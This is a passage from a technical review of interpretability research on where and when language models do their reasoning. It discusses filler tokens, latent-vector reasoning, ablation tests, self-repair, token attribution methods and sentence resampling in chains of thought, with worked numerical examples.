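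Attention probes trained on 16 cases predicted the direction of the leaning for up to 95% of sentences in other cases. This suggests that the leaning is already present in the cells before the interruption. But the probes were trained on forced verdicts, so they can't confirm that the model would have reached the same verdicts without being interrupted. They also did poorly on judgements outside law.

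In 18 of the 92 cases, ten runs produced between three and seven verdicts of each kind. The cells over the prompt are the same in every run, so they can't have determined the verdict. It must have depended on the text the model wrote in that run, or on the random choice of the verdict token at the end. The swings in the forced verdicts suggest that it depended on the text, but the project covers too few cases to say how general this is.

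### When the words carry no content

A written chain gives a model words to read and additional columns to compute in. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, provide the columns without the words. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to use them. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from replacing a chain with dots. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers can learn to use filler, but only with special training on steps that can be done in parallel. Greenblatt later reported gains in recent commercial models without such training.

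The next filler dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer. Filler can therefore help only with work that fits within the depth of a single forward pass.

Brauer and colleagues tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions the models had to answer without written reasoning. The figures show accuracy without filler and with an amount of filler that helped.

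| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a fact, such as Mozart's age at death | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Name a letter in a word the model has to recall, such as a city | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler on the first task, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help at all, as expected, because computation at those positions can't use the question, which comes later. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition, so the effect isn't universal.

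When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two numbers and add them, the logit lens showed the first number most clearly early in the filler tokens and the second later on. In correct answers, the sum appeared in the top layers just before the answer. In wrong answers, both numbers appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

The researchers tested whether the model uses these cells by transplanting the filler's cache entries from one question to a second. With 100 dots and a single recalled fact, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the ranking and became the output in 13% of cases. On the equations, it rose from 236th to 15th but became the output in only 6%. The filler therefore influences the answer but usually doesn't determine it, which makes sense because the model can still read the second question.

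In the two-fact task, the filler's influence came mostly from the 12 positions where the first number was often readable. Transplanting only those positions produced 93% of the shift from transplanting the whole filler. Transplanting the other 41 had little effect.

Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden steps without knowing them in advance. They pooled the logit-lens readings over the filler and gave the 50 strongest words to another language model, which saw neither the question nor the answer. When the original model had answered correctly, the second model's top two guesses included the intermediate results in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the task and model. The rate for DeepSeek V3 on two-fact addition fell from 82% to 36% when the researchers left only numbers in the list, because names of elements had helped identify the right numbers. They tested the method only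 on tasks whose intermediate steps are easy to name.

When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its working, each value in the equations became readable just before the model wrote it, much as in the arithmetic study by Kudo and colleagues. When filler dots replaced the working, the values were spread across the dots and appeared in the same order, from lower to higher layers, as when the model answered immediately.

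### Reasoning in vectors

Latent reasoning models replace written steps with vectors. In two such models, Coconut and CODI, the last layer's output vector at one token position becomes the input at the next, though CODI first passes it through a small network. Unlike a filler token such as a dot, this vector can carry a result from the last layer back to the first, so each latent token lets the model do another full pass of work in series.

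Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained small models of both kinds to use six latent tokens, then made them answer after using fewer. On two sets of logic puzzles about which categories an entity belongs to, the models rarely needed any latent tokens to reach their final answer. Earlier researchers had argued that Coconut uses these tokens to search several paths at once. The models might still search while reading the prompt, but they evidently don't need the latent tokens to do so.

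On GSM8k-Aug, a set of school arithmetic problems, the models did need some of their latent tokens. But a model always trained with latent tokens may come to depend on them even when the task doesn't require them. To check this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer in three ways: directly, with latent tokens, or with written reasoning. On arithmetic, latent tokens clearly beat answering directly in only one of four models, by 5.9 percentage points. Written reasoning beat latent reasoning in all four, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

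The researchers then looked for solutions inside the latent tokens of the models trained only on latent reasoning. In one problem, the task was to find the total time someone spends on three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus. The top vocabulary entries for successive latent tokens included the two subtotals, 30 and 40, and the answer, 70. Across the four models, the researchers found a complete valid solution in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, compared with 2% to 8% when they looked for solutions taken from other problems. These figures allow a solution to use numbers from the question even if they don't appear in the latent tokens. In three of the models, the latent tokens held mainly the results of calculations, and the rate fell to between 8% and 17% when the question's numbers had to appear there too.

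In a further test, the researchers changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed accordingly. For the Coconut version of GPT-2, every step passed three such checks in 67% of correctly answered problems. This makes a coincidence unlikely, but they changed only the question, not the latent tokens, so they don't claim that the model uses the decoded steps. Both designs learn from written solutions, which may be why their vectors are easy to put into words.

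### How the timing varies with the task

For questions that require recalling a single fact, a capable model usually has the answer before it writes anything. For ordering puzzles and step-by-step arithmetic, the answer forms during the chain. The same is true of most difficult mathematics and science questions, although the answer is often settled well before the chain ends. The large losses that He and colleagues found when they replaced finished chains are consistent with this. Questions that combine two facts fall in between, and Gemma had the answer early in fewer than half of those it got right.

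When a model writes a forecast, its reasoning often starts from the answer it ends with. Its verdict in a closely balanced legal case can change up to the last sentences. These legal cases give the only hint that the answer may form after the reasoning, when the final token is randomly sampled.

These groupings depend on the model as well as the question, since a larger model may recall an answer that a smaller one has to work out. Most of the evidence for early answers comes from decoding and forcing, which show that an answer was available. Few studies have tested whether the model went on to use it.

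## What do accuracy tests show when parts are removed?

To test whether a model needs information that a probe or lens can detect, researchers often remove part of the model or its text and count how many questions it still answers correctly.

### From a score to a comparison

An ordinary test score can't show where a model's reasoning takes place. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions like the Dallas one right. It may have worked out the state each time, memorised which capital goes with which city, or used a shortcut, such as naming the largest city in the area and often being right by luck. The score is 80% in every case because it depends only on the answers.

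Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, found that a model's accuracy can also differ widely from that of a probe reading its cells. They trained probes to pick the right answer from the top cell of the last token, and compared the results with the models' written answers. The tasks were logic puzzles, deductions, competition mathematics and a factual control, in 16 versions. In 10 of these, a probe applied before the model had written anything was more accurate than the model's written answers. Further training improved the written answers much more than it improved these early probes. On multiple-choice mathematics, the best gain in accuracy over the base model was 54 percentage points for written answers but only 12 for the probe.

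The early reading also barely predicted which questions the model would get right, even though the right answer was often readable at that point. The researchers paired questions the model answered correctly with ones it got wrong, and checked how often the probe had favoured the right answer more strongly on the question the model got right. A result of 0.5 would mean no connection. For an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the figure on three hard tasks was 0.55 to 0.59 before the chain of thought and 0.70 to 0.86 after it.

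The probe's early advantage is partly an artefact of its training, which used labelled examples of each task and also adjusted a small part of the model's input. On a model with random weights, the same procedure scored 55% to 57% in the easier multiple-choice deductions, where guessing would give 25%.

To see whether the probe improved because of what the chain contained or just because of its length, Zhang, Li and colleagues replaced the chain with an equal number of dots, or with reasoning about an unrelated problem. Neither helped. An accuracy test relies on the same kind of comparison. A researcher removes the part of interest, then removes a random part of equal size from the intact model, and subtracts:

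specific loss = accuracy without the random part − accuracy without the chosen part

For example, if a model scores 80% intact, 70% without 30 random attention heads and 30% without 30 chosen ones, removing the chosen heads lowers accuracy by 50 points, but only 40 of those points are specific to them. The other 10 are the loss expected from removing any 30 heads. A random set may include an important head, so researchers should average the results over several random sets. Testing the damaged model on a different kind of task, as Gurnee and colleagues did after removing J-lens directions from Claude, also helps show whether the removed part matters for reasoning in particular or for everything the model does.

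### Middle layers or late layers?

Two papers from early 2026 reach different conclusions about which layers matter most for reasoning. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that abstract reasoning forms mainly in the middle layers, while *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) finds it concentrated in the late layers.

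Zhang, Shen and colleagues first scored attention heads by comparing them in pairs, using the size of each head's output at every token a model generated on ten school maths problems from GSM8K. A head scores high if it and its partners together carry information about what they will do next that neither carries alone, and low if they mostly duplicate each other. In Qwen3-8B, the high-scoring heads cluster in the middle layers, where probes also detected abstract patterns best. For example, a probe trained on sequences like "cat dog dog cat" could identify the same pattern in "oil pig pig oil".

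The researchers then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the residual stream:

disturbance = size of the change in the later layer's contribution / size of its original contribution

If a layer normally adds a vector of length 10, and skipping an earlier layer changes that vector by 4, the disturbance is 0.4. Skipping middle layers tended to cause the most disturbance. But this does not measure accuracy, since later layers might change a lot while the answer stays the same. It is also a poor measure of late layers' importance, because the last layer has no later layer to disturb even though it acts directly on the answer.

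For their accuracy test, they removed more and more heads and measured accuracy on GSM8K. It fell fastest when they removed the highest-scoring heads first, more slowly with random heads, and slowest when they removed the lowest-scoring heads first. They report this pattern for all five models they tested, though their summary across models records only whether the pattern appeared, not how much accuracy fell. The test shows that the score identifies heads that matter for accuracy, but showing that depth is what matters would require a comparison with random heads from the same layers.

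"Middle" is also used loosely here. The high-scoring region runs from early to middle layers in Qwen3-4B, while high- and low-scoring heads alternate in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers count any concentration away from the outermost layers as support.

Li and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 28-layer model that takes images and text, and measured how often it got text-only maths problems wrong. Errors rose most when the skipped layer was in the last third of the model. Li and colleagues stress that such a result shows that a layer is necessary, but not that it is solely responsible.

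| | Zhang, Shen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma3-12B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Problems | GSM8K | GSM8K and MATH-500, without images |
| Outcome of skipping a layer | Change in what later layers add | Rise in wrong answers |
| Outcome of removing heads | Fall in accuracy, compared with random heads | Not tested |
| Region | Middle layers | Layers 19 to 27, counting from 0 |

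The two papers measure different things, so both could be right. Middle layers may form representations that many later layers use, while the last third turns them into an answer. The regions may also overlap. In Claude Opus 4.5, the intermediate results 21 and 42 affected the answer at about 71% and 79% of the way through the layers, both in the last third.

The case for late layers also has weaknesses. The model could write at most 128 tokens per problem, which is short for competition mathematics, so skipping a layer might raise the error rate just by making its answers longer. Late layers also prepare the next word, so damaging them could impair the model's ability to write out a solution it had otherwise worked out. A text task that requires little reasoning would help separate these effects.

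Li and colleagues instead compare reasoning with vision, which they place in the early and middle layers. But they located vision with a different intervention, replacing the cells over the image with cells from another image, one layer at a time. This stops affecting the answer once the necessary information has reached the text columns, just as copying the city's cell in Gemma stopped working after the handoff. It therefore shows when information leaves the image columns, while skipping a layer shows whether the model needs that layer.

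They also studied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This training raised one model's score on text-only mathematics from 26 to 34. The researchers repeated it with a third of the layers frozen, so that training couldn't change them. They describe a pronounced drop in reasoning when the late layers were frozen, but their figures don't show one on this test:

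| Layers frozen during training | Score on text-only mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 34 |
| Early third | 36 |
| Middle third | 38 |
| Late third | 34 |

In another test, researchers copied layers from a model that had undergone reinforcement learning into its earlier version. Copying the middle and late thirds together was the only partial combination that improved text reasoning in all three model families, but the gains were only 3, 1 and 4 points, and even with 500 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. In one family, copying only the early third raised the score from 60 to 79, although the fully trained model scored 62. That is hard to explain with a late-layer account. These experiments also test where training makes useful changes, and a model might reason in layers that training did not change.

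### Heads that carry out a deduction

Removing individual attention heads gives a finer test than removing whole layers. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) looked for the heads that four open models use in one kind of deduction. The models receive facts, written as letters, and rules for deriving new ones, such as "if F and K, then E". Following examples, they write their reasoning in a fixed notation that names the facts and the rule used in each step.

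Most of the tokens in this notation are easy to predict. The models were mainly uncertain when they had to choose a fact, decide whether to add another, or choose a rule. For each of these choices, the researchers made pairs of prompts that differed in a fact or rule, so that the right choice changed. They copied one head's output from the original run into the changed run and calculated

effect of the head = average of [P(original choice, with the patch) − P(original choice, without it)]

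Copying a head's output at the altered fact or rule reveals heads that read it, while copying at the token just before the choice reveals those that help make the decision. In all four models, the reading heads were in lower layers than the decision heads. A single head in Llama-3.1-8B had an effect of more than 30 percentage points on the choice of rule.

Nguyen and colleagues then removed the five strongest reading heads and the five strongest decision heads for each choice, or eight of each in the larger Phi-4. This was about 3% of all heads. Before the removal, Qwen3-8B got about 65% of the steps right and Llama-3.1-8B about 50%. Afterwards, all four models got almost none right. Removing a random 3% of heads, averaged over three draws, lowered accuracy far less. Even removing the heads for just one choice lowered it more than the random removal did.

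The result depends on counting correct steps, because final answers can be right by chance. With parts removed, Phi-4 still gave the right final answer 44.6% of the time on ProntoQA, a set of true-or-false deductions, and 29.2% of the time on ProofWriter, which has three possible answers. Guessing would give 50% and 33%. The models still wrote in the correct notation, but their reasoning was wrong, and the researchers attribute the remaining right answers mainly to guessing.

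This is strong evidence that a small set of heads is necessary for these deductions. The researchers chose the heads using artificial letter puzzles, but removing them also damaged performance on two established benchmarks. The notation stayed intact, which suggests that the models could still copy a format but had lost the ability to choose the right facts and rules.

But the heads also matter for tasks other than deduction. Removing all of them lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by substantially more than removing random heads did. Some of the heads in Llama read facts, rules and the conditions of rules alike. The study leaves out the MLPs and uses the same symbolic notation throughout, so it doesn't show that these heads are enough for a deduction or that the models use them when reasoning in ordinary prose.

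### Swapping features between prompts

Another approach is to insert something from a more successful run and see whether it helps. Chen, Plaat and van Stein tried this in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (AAAI 2026), using GSM8K and two Pythia models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They gave each model the same problem in two prompts, one that began with three worked examples showing the reasoning step by step and one that contained only the problem.

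To exchange part of a cell, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a cell as a long list of amounts, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the cell from the list. Each entry in the list is called a feature. Training minimises

error in rebuilding the cell + λ × sum of the amounts

where λ sets how strongly the second term pushes amounts towards zero. The researchers replaced K features in the run without examples with their values from the run with examples, rebuilt the cell and let the model continue.

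The experiments measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer, not accuracy. With natural logarithms, an increase of 3.2 multiplies the probability by about 25. That could raise it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 400, and the model would still almost always get the problem wrong.

In the larger model, the swap consistently made the correct answer more likely. In one setting, two features were enough to raise its log-probability by more than 3.2, and adding more features made little difference. The swap did not reliably help the smaller model, which often did worse.

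Chen and colleagues swapped the features that differed most between the two runs. As a control, they also swapped random features, which often worked better in the larger model, with one example showing an improvement from 1.2 to 4.3. They conclude that useful information is spread widely over moderately active features rather than concentrated in a few strong ones.

The control counts against the idea that the top-ranked features are special. Without it, the experiment would have seemed to locate special features. The evidence that reasoning is spread widely across features is weaker. According to the paper, the random features come from the whole list. Most entries are zero, so swapping a handful of them should usually change very little. But the autoencoder never rebuilds a cell exactly, so passing a cell through it changes the cell even without a swap. Both kinds of swap include this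 step, so comparing them can't rule it out as a source of the gain.

The experiment also changed only one cell, at layer 2 over the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so it tests the effect of seeing worked examples, not of writing a chain of thought. Layer 2 is a third of the way up the smaller model's 6 layers but only a sixteenth of the way up the larger model's 32. The models' results may differ because of this relative depth as well as the models' sizes.

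### When two routes lead to the same answer

A model may use a part even if removing it doesn't lower accuracy. Suppose a model has two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin". Route A works out the state, and route B is a remembered link between the city and the capital. Each adds 3 to the score for "Austin", while "Houston" always scores 2.

| Removed | Score for "Austin" | Score for "Houston" | Answer |
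|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 2 | Austin |
| Route A | 3 | 2 | Austin |
| Route B | 3 | 2 | Austin |
| Both | 0 | 2 | Houston |

If all the test questions work this way, accuracy stays at 100% when either route alone is removed and falls to 0% when both are. A researcher who tested one route at a time would conclude that the model needs neither. The lead of "Austin" over "Houston" is more informative here, because it falls from 4 to 1 when either route is removed.

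We can describe the arrangement by comparing the joint loss with the separate ones:

interaction = loss(A and B) − loss(A) − loss(B)

The interaction is the accuracy drop from removing both routes minus the drops from removing each one alone. If either route is enough by itself, the interaction is 100 − 0 − 0 = 100 points. If the model needs both, removing one lowers accuracy by 100 points and removing the other as well lowers it no further, so the interaction is 100 − 100 − 100 = −100. Averaging the drop from removing a route first with the drop from removing it second gives each route 50 points in both cases, so this score doesn't show whether the routes are alternatives or both required.

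In this example, removing one route doesn't change what the others do. In a real model, the remaining parts may change what they do after a removal, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was removed during factual recall, another could compensate. It also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the model's leading answer. If such a layer normally subtracts 2 from the score for "Austin" but stops doing so once the answer is weaker, removing a contribution of 3 lowers the final score by only 1.

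Self-repair can hide a part's role even when researchers use the more sensitive measure. Suppose instead that route A adds 6, and route B adds 6 only when A is missing. Removing either route then leaves the lead of "Austin" at 4. A researcher would have to remove both to discover the second route. A model with 28 layers has 378 pairs of layers to test, and one with 1,024 attention heads has more than half a million pairs of heads. Removing a whole group, as Nguyen and colleagues did, avoids that search, but it can't show which members of the group the model needed.

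Zhang, Shen and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-14B may compensate for removed attention heads better than smaller models. If so, a head could look less important in a larger model even if it does the same work when the model is intact.

### Damage from the removal itself

Accuracy can also fall too far, because zeroing a part can give later layers inputs that they don't normally receive. Suppose a head outputs two numbers. The first is always 5, and the second varies between −1 and 1 depending on the prompt. Later layers may rely on the constant 5. Setting the head's output to zero removes it, so the model could fail even if it never used the second number. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts would keep the 5 and remove only the variation.

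All three studies that removed layers or heads either set their outputs to zero or bypassed them. Comparing the results with those from removing random heads helps, but only if the random heads' outputs have constants of similar size. Heads chosen for their large effects may well have larger constants. Copying in a value from another prompt usually keeps a cell closer to normal, but the model then has to combine a cell from the Oakland prompt with others from the Dallas prompt.

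Removing text can cause a similar problem. He and colleagues trained small models to do addition, and the models' accuracy fell to chance without a chain of thought, even though the task doesn't strictly require one.

### Finding a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) shows that a fact can be changed by editing layers other than the ones where it seems to be stored, though we might expect those layers to be the best place to edit. To locate a fact, Hase and colleagues used causal tracing, which scrambles the subject of a sentence, such as a person's name, restores the model's internal values at one place, and measures how far the right answer recovers. They then edited the weights of an MLP layer to make the model give a different answer. The strength of the tracing effect at a layer was almost useless for predicting how well an edit there would work.

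This makes sense because an edit can change the answer without altering the stored fact, by adding something on the way to the output that outweighs it. Zahedi and colleagues found something similar in Gemma-3-4B-it. Adding the direction for "Tokyo" to the last token's cell set the answer many layers before the country's information normally reaches that column.

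## Which written steps carry the reasoning?

Accuracy tests average over many questions, so they can't show which sentence of a particular chain of thought mattered. Saliency scores can, because they analyze one output at a time. But the scores depend heavily on the method, especially on what researchers assume would happen to the rest of the chain if one sentence changed.

### Scoring the words of a prompt

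Take the Dallas prompt, and let F be the log-probability of "Austin". The simplest score uses the gradient, which gives the change in F per unit change in each number of a token's starting vector. Multiplying each number by its gradient and adding up the products gives

gradient × input for token i = e(i) · ∂F/∂e(i)

where e(i) is the token's starting vector.

A gradient only describes the effect of small changes. Suppose F rises with the amount of evidence for Texas until that amount reaches 1, and then stays flat. If the prompt supplies 2 units, a small change in the amount doesn't change F, so the gradient and the score are both 0, even though removing all the evidence would lower F by 1.

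Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a path. The path starts at a baseline b, such as a prompt of uninformative tokens, and runs in a straight line to the real prompt e:

IG(i) = (e(i) − b(i)) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(e − b))/∂e(i) dα

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the 2 units gives 1, the amount the evidence adds to F. The scores of all the tokens add up to F(e) − F(b). But the scores depend on the choice of baseline, and the points along the path are blended vectors that don't match any actual word.

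*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs instead of following the path, one on the original prompt and one with an end-of-sequence marker replacing each token under study. For every operation in the model, it uses the slope between the values observed in the two runs. In the example, this slope is (1 − 0) / (2 − 0) = 0.5, the same as the average along the path.

When two factors change together, the method splits their joint effect equally between them. If an attention weight rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3, the product rises by 1.4. The method multiplies each factor's change by the average of the other factor, which assigns 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to the weight and 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the value. The token scores again add up to the total change in F, and a token that made the output less likely gets a negative score.

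Measuring a step's influence by attention weights takes less compute, since the model calculates them anyway. But a weight only shows how strongly a head reads a cell, not how much that cell contributes to the head's output. If a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and a value of size 0.1, and another a weight of 0.2 and a value of size 2, the second contributes five times as much. Many heads also put a lot of weight on the first token of any text, whatever it is, which researchers call an attention sink. And above the first layer, cells contain information from earlier tokens, so a head that attends to the column over "is" may be reading what that column has gathered about Dallas.

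Researchers can also delete a token and measure what happens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) defines the score of a prompt token as

A(i) = log [P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt without token i)]

If "Austin" has a probability of 0.8 with "Dallas" in the prompt and 0.1 without it, the score is log 8, or about 2.1. The score measures the effect of actually changing the prompt, unlike a gradient. But if the prompt says "Dallas, Texas", deleting either word alone may have little effect on the probability, as with the two routes to "Austin" in the last section.

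### Why the last sentence gets the credit

Suppose the model writes "Dallas is in Texas. The capital of Texas is Austin. So the answer is" and then "Austin". If we delete "Dallas" from the question but leave this text in place, the model will almost certainly still answer "Austin". So "Dallas" in the question gets a deletion score close to zero, even though the model would have written a different chain without it. The sentence that states the answer gets most of the credit, because the model can copy the answer from it.

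Gradients have a similar problem. A gradient can follow the question's influence where columns over the answer read cells over the question. But the question also affected which words the model wrote. Each written word is a single choice from the vocabulary, and the gradient treats that choice as fixed, so it misses any influence that passed through the choice of words.

Many methods discard even more. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, describe the usual procedure, which scores every earlier token for its effect on each answer token, then adds up only the prompt tokens' scores. The score of the written word "Texas" is therefore dropped, even if the answer "Austin" depended mostly on it. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, separates the input's direct contribution from the contribution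 that passes through intermediate reasoning tokens, and reports that existing methods overlook visual cues.

### Following influence back through the chain

Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, keeps the scores between written tokens and uses them to pass credit back to earlier tokens. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each written token add up to 1.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose "Texas" in the chain gets 0.9 of its influence from "Dallas" and 0.1 from "capital", while "Austin" gets 0.7 from "Texas", 0.1 from "Dallas" and 0.2 from "capital". Counting only direct influence, "capital" matters twice as much as "Dallas". Passing the credit for "Texas" back to the prompt gives

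Dallas: 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73

capital: 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27

For a longer chain, the researchers put all the direct influences into a matrix A and compute

total influence = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct influence, the second covers paths through one intermediate token, and so on. The sum comes to an end because influence only runs forwards in the text.

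They tested this with five ways of computing the direct scores. In a deletion test, they removed prompt sentences in order of score and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. A faster fall gives a smaller area under the curve and suggests that the scores were highest for the sentences the output depended on. CAGE gave a smaller area in all 80 comparisons, by an average of 16% for maths problems and 11% for the two other datasets.

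The researchers also padded maths problems with the words "Unrelated sentence" and measured the proportion of original sentences that received a roughly equal share of the credit. On Llama 3 8B, CAGE raised this proportion from 0.26 to 0.44 with deletion scores, but with integrated gradients it was 0.16 without CAGE and 0.15 with it. So passing credit back doesn't help much if the direct scores are poor. The test assumes that the model relies equally on every original sentence, though some may only give background.

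A drawback of rescaling the influences to 1 is that each written token passes on a full unit of credit, even if it belongs to a stock phrase that the model would have written after any question. Setting negative scores to zero also hides words that counted against the answer. But Walker and Ewetz found that their results got substantially worse without either rule. They present the graph as an abstraction rather than a description of the model's internal computation.

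Liang and colleagues instead keep the signs and explain the whole response at once. They let F be the sum of the log-probabilities of every token in the reasoning and the answer, so "Dallas" gets credit for making both "Texas" and "Austin" likely. In deletion tests on Qwen3-8B, their scores gave the smallest area on ten of 13 tasks. On competition mathematics the area was 0.23, compared with 0.35 for FlashTrace, an earlier method that also follows influence through long responses. FlashTrace did better on the three tasks in which the model has to look up several different keys in a long text, but not on the three that require finding several values of a single key.

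But a chain may have thousands of tokens and the answer only a few, so a word in the prompt could score highly just by affecting how the model phrases its reasoning. The text also stays fixed, so we can't tell from the scores what the model would have written instead.

### Rewriting the chain from one sentence

To find that out, researchers have to let the model write again. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) does this one sentence at a time, and uses the term "thought anchor" for a sentence with an outsized influence on the rest of the reasoning. The main experiments in the paper's fourth version use DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 48-layer reasoning model, and ten difficult problems from the MATH dataset that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, the researchers kept one chain that reached the right answer and one that didn't. These 20 chains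 average 144 sentences.

Scoring a sentence S takes two sets of 100 continuations. In the first, the model starts from the point just before S, writes a new sentence T, and continues to a final answer. In the second, it keeps S and continues from there. The runs that replace one sentence also serve as the runs that keep the sentence before it, so a chain of 144 sentences takes about 14,400 continuations.

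Often, T says much the same as S, in which case the comparison reveals little. The researchers therefore convert each sentence into a vector with a separate language model and keep only the runs in which the cosine between S and T is below 0.8, the median for all such pairs. They define the counterfactual importance of S as

importance(S) = D(answers when a dissimilar T replaces S ‖ answers when S stays)

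where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

D(p ‖ q) = sum over answers a of p(a) · log [p(a) / q(a)]

For example, if the model gives two answers equally often without S, but gives them 90% and 10% of the time with S, the importance of S is 0.51. If S made no difference, its importance would be 0. The measure is never negative, so a sentence that leads the model into a mistake can score as highly as one that corrects a mistake. The measure also becomes unreliable when few of the replacements differ from S, for instance fewer than ten.

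In one problem, the model has to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and a leading zero doesn't count. Between sentences 6 and 12, the share of continuations that end correctly falls steadily. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal first, and the share rises sharply. In some runs where this sentence was replaced, the model started converting individual digits instead and got the wrong answer.

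### Why plans score higher than calculations

Across the 20 chains, sentences that make a plan, express doubt or backtrack had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that recall a fact or carry out a calculation. The same pattern appeared in a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

They also used forced answers, which other researchers use to find when a model settles on an answer. They made the model answer 100 times before each sentence and 100 times after it, then compared the two distributions of answers. Sentences containing calculations changed the distribution most.

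Invented figures for a plan and the calculation that follows it show how this can happen:

| Point in the chain | Right answer if forced now | Right answer if the model continues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the plan | 5% | 40% |
| After the plan | 5% | 85% |
| After the calculation | 90% | 90% |

The plan doesn't help a model that has to answer immediately, because the model hasn't calculated anything yet. But if the model can continue, the plan makes it much more likely to do the right calculation. By the time the calculation appears, the outcome is mostly settled. Replacing that sentence makes little difference because the model will usually do the same calculation in other words.

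Bogdan and colleagues argue that resampling is the more informative method, and it is better for finding where the outcome was still open. But the model may still need a sentence that scores low. In the cup puzzle, once a model has decided to write out the order after every instruction, each new line is almost fully determined. Resampling would rarely produce a different line, so the measured importance of these lines would be low or impossible to estimate. Yet the model can't solve a long puzzle without them. The plan determines which calculation the model does, and later steps use the results of that calculation.

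The choice of problems also favours plans, because a good approach can determine whether the model solves a problem it only sometimes gets right. No single sentence could change the final answers much on a problem the model always solves, even if the model needed every calculation.

A variant of the method measures how one sentence affects another instead of the final answer:

effect of S on a later sentence = P(it appears when S stays) − P(it appears when a dissimilar T replaces S)

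Here a sentence "appears" if the new chain contains a sentence whose cosine similarity to it is above 0.8. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the probability that the model would go through its steps again by 0.32. Another sentence, which added up the model's count of fours, lowered the probability that it would later recheck part of that count by 0.22.

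### Which sentences does the model look back at?

Bogdan and colleagues also looked for attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from all those at least four sentences later. They measured how uneven the result was by its kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (attention − mean)⁴ / variance²

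Kurtosis is high when a few sentences receive far more attention than the rest. The researchers call the heads with the highest values receiver heads. The same heads tended to score highly on different halves of the problem set (a correlation of 0.67). The top 16 also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads, though the average was already 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. Plans, doubts and checks received the most attention, and calculations received little.

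To test whether the model needs these heads, the researchers removed them and compared the damage with that from removing other heads in the same layers. The intact model solved 64% of a set of 32 problems.

| Heads removed, out of 1,920 | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 49% | 53% |
| 512 | 28% | 37% |

Removing 128 heads made no significant difference in either case. Removing 512 produced a statistically significant gap of about ten points, but 512 is more than a quarter of the model's heads. The experiment suggests that receiver heads matter somewhat more than other heads, but it doesn't show that a small group of them controls the reasoning.

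A sentence's position also affects its score. A late sentence shares attention with more sentences, which lowers its score, but the sentences that can attend to it are closer, which raises its score. Leaving out the nearest sentences reduces the effect of closeness but doesn't remove it.

Attention weights don't show what a sentence causes, so the researchers also hid one sentence at a time by blocking all attention to it in every layer and head. They then measured how much the predicted probabilities changed for each later token of the original chain. Because the intermediate sentences stay the same, this method aims to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another, while resampling also includes effects that pass through new text. The drawback is that the model doesn't normally process text with a sentence hidden from it.

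In the binary-digits problem, hiding the first sentence to cast doubt on the answer of 20 markedly affected the later sentence that gave 19 and the one that finally explained the discrepancy. These links make sense to a reader, but the researchers chose this example to illustrate their methods.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, delete the sentence instead of hiding it. Their method, AttriCoT, removes each sentence of the question and the chain in turn and records the average log-probability per token of every later sentence. It then fits a linear model:

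log-probability of sentence t = constant + sum of b(s, t) over the earlier sentences s still present

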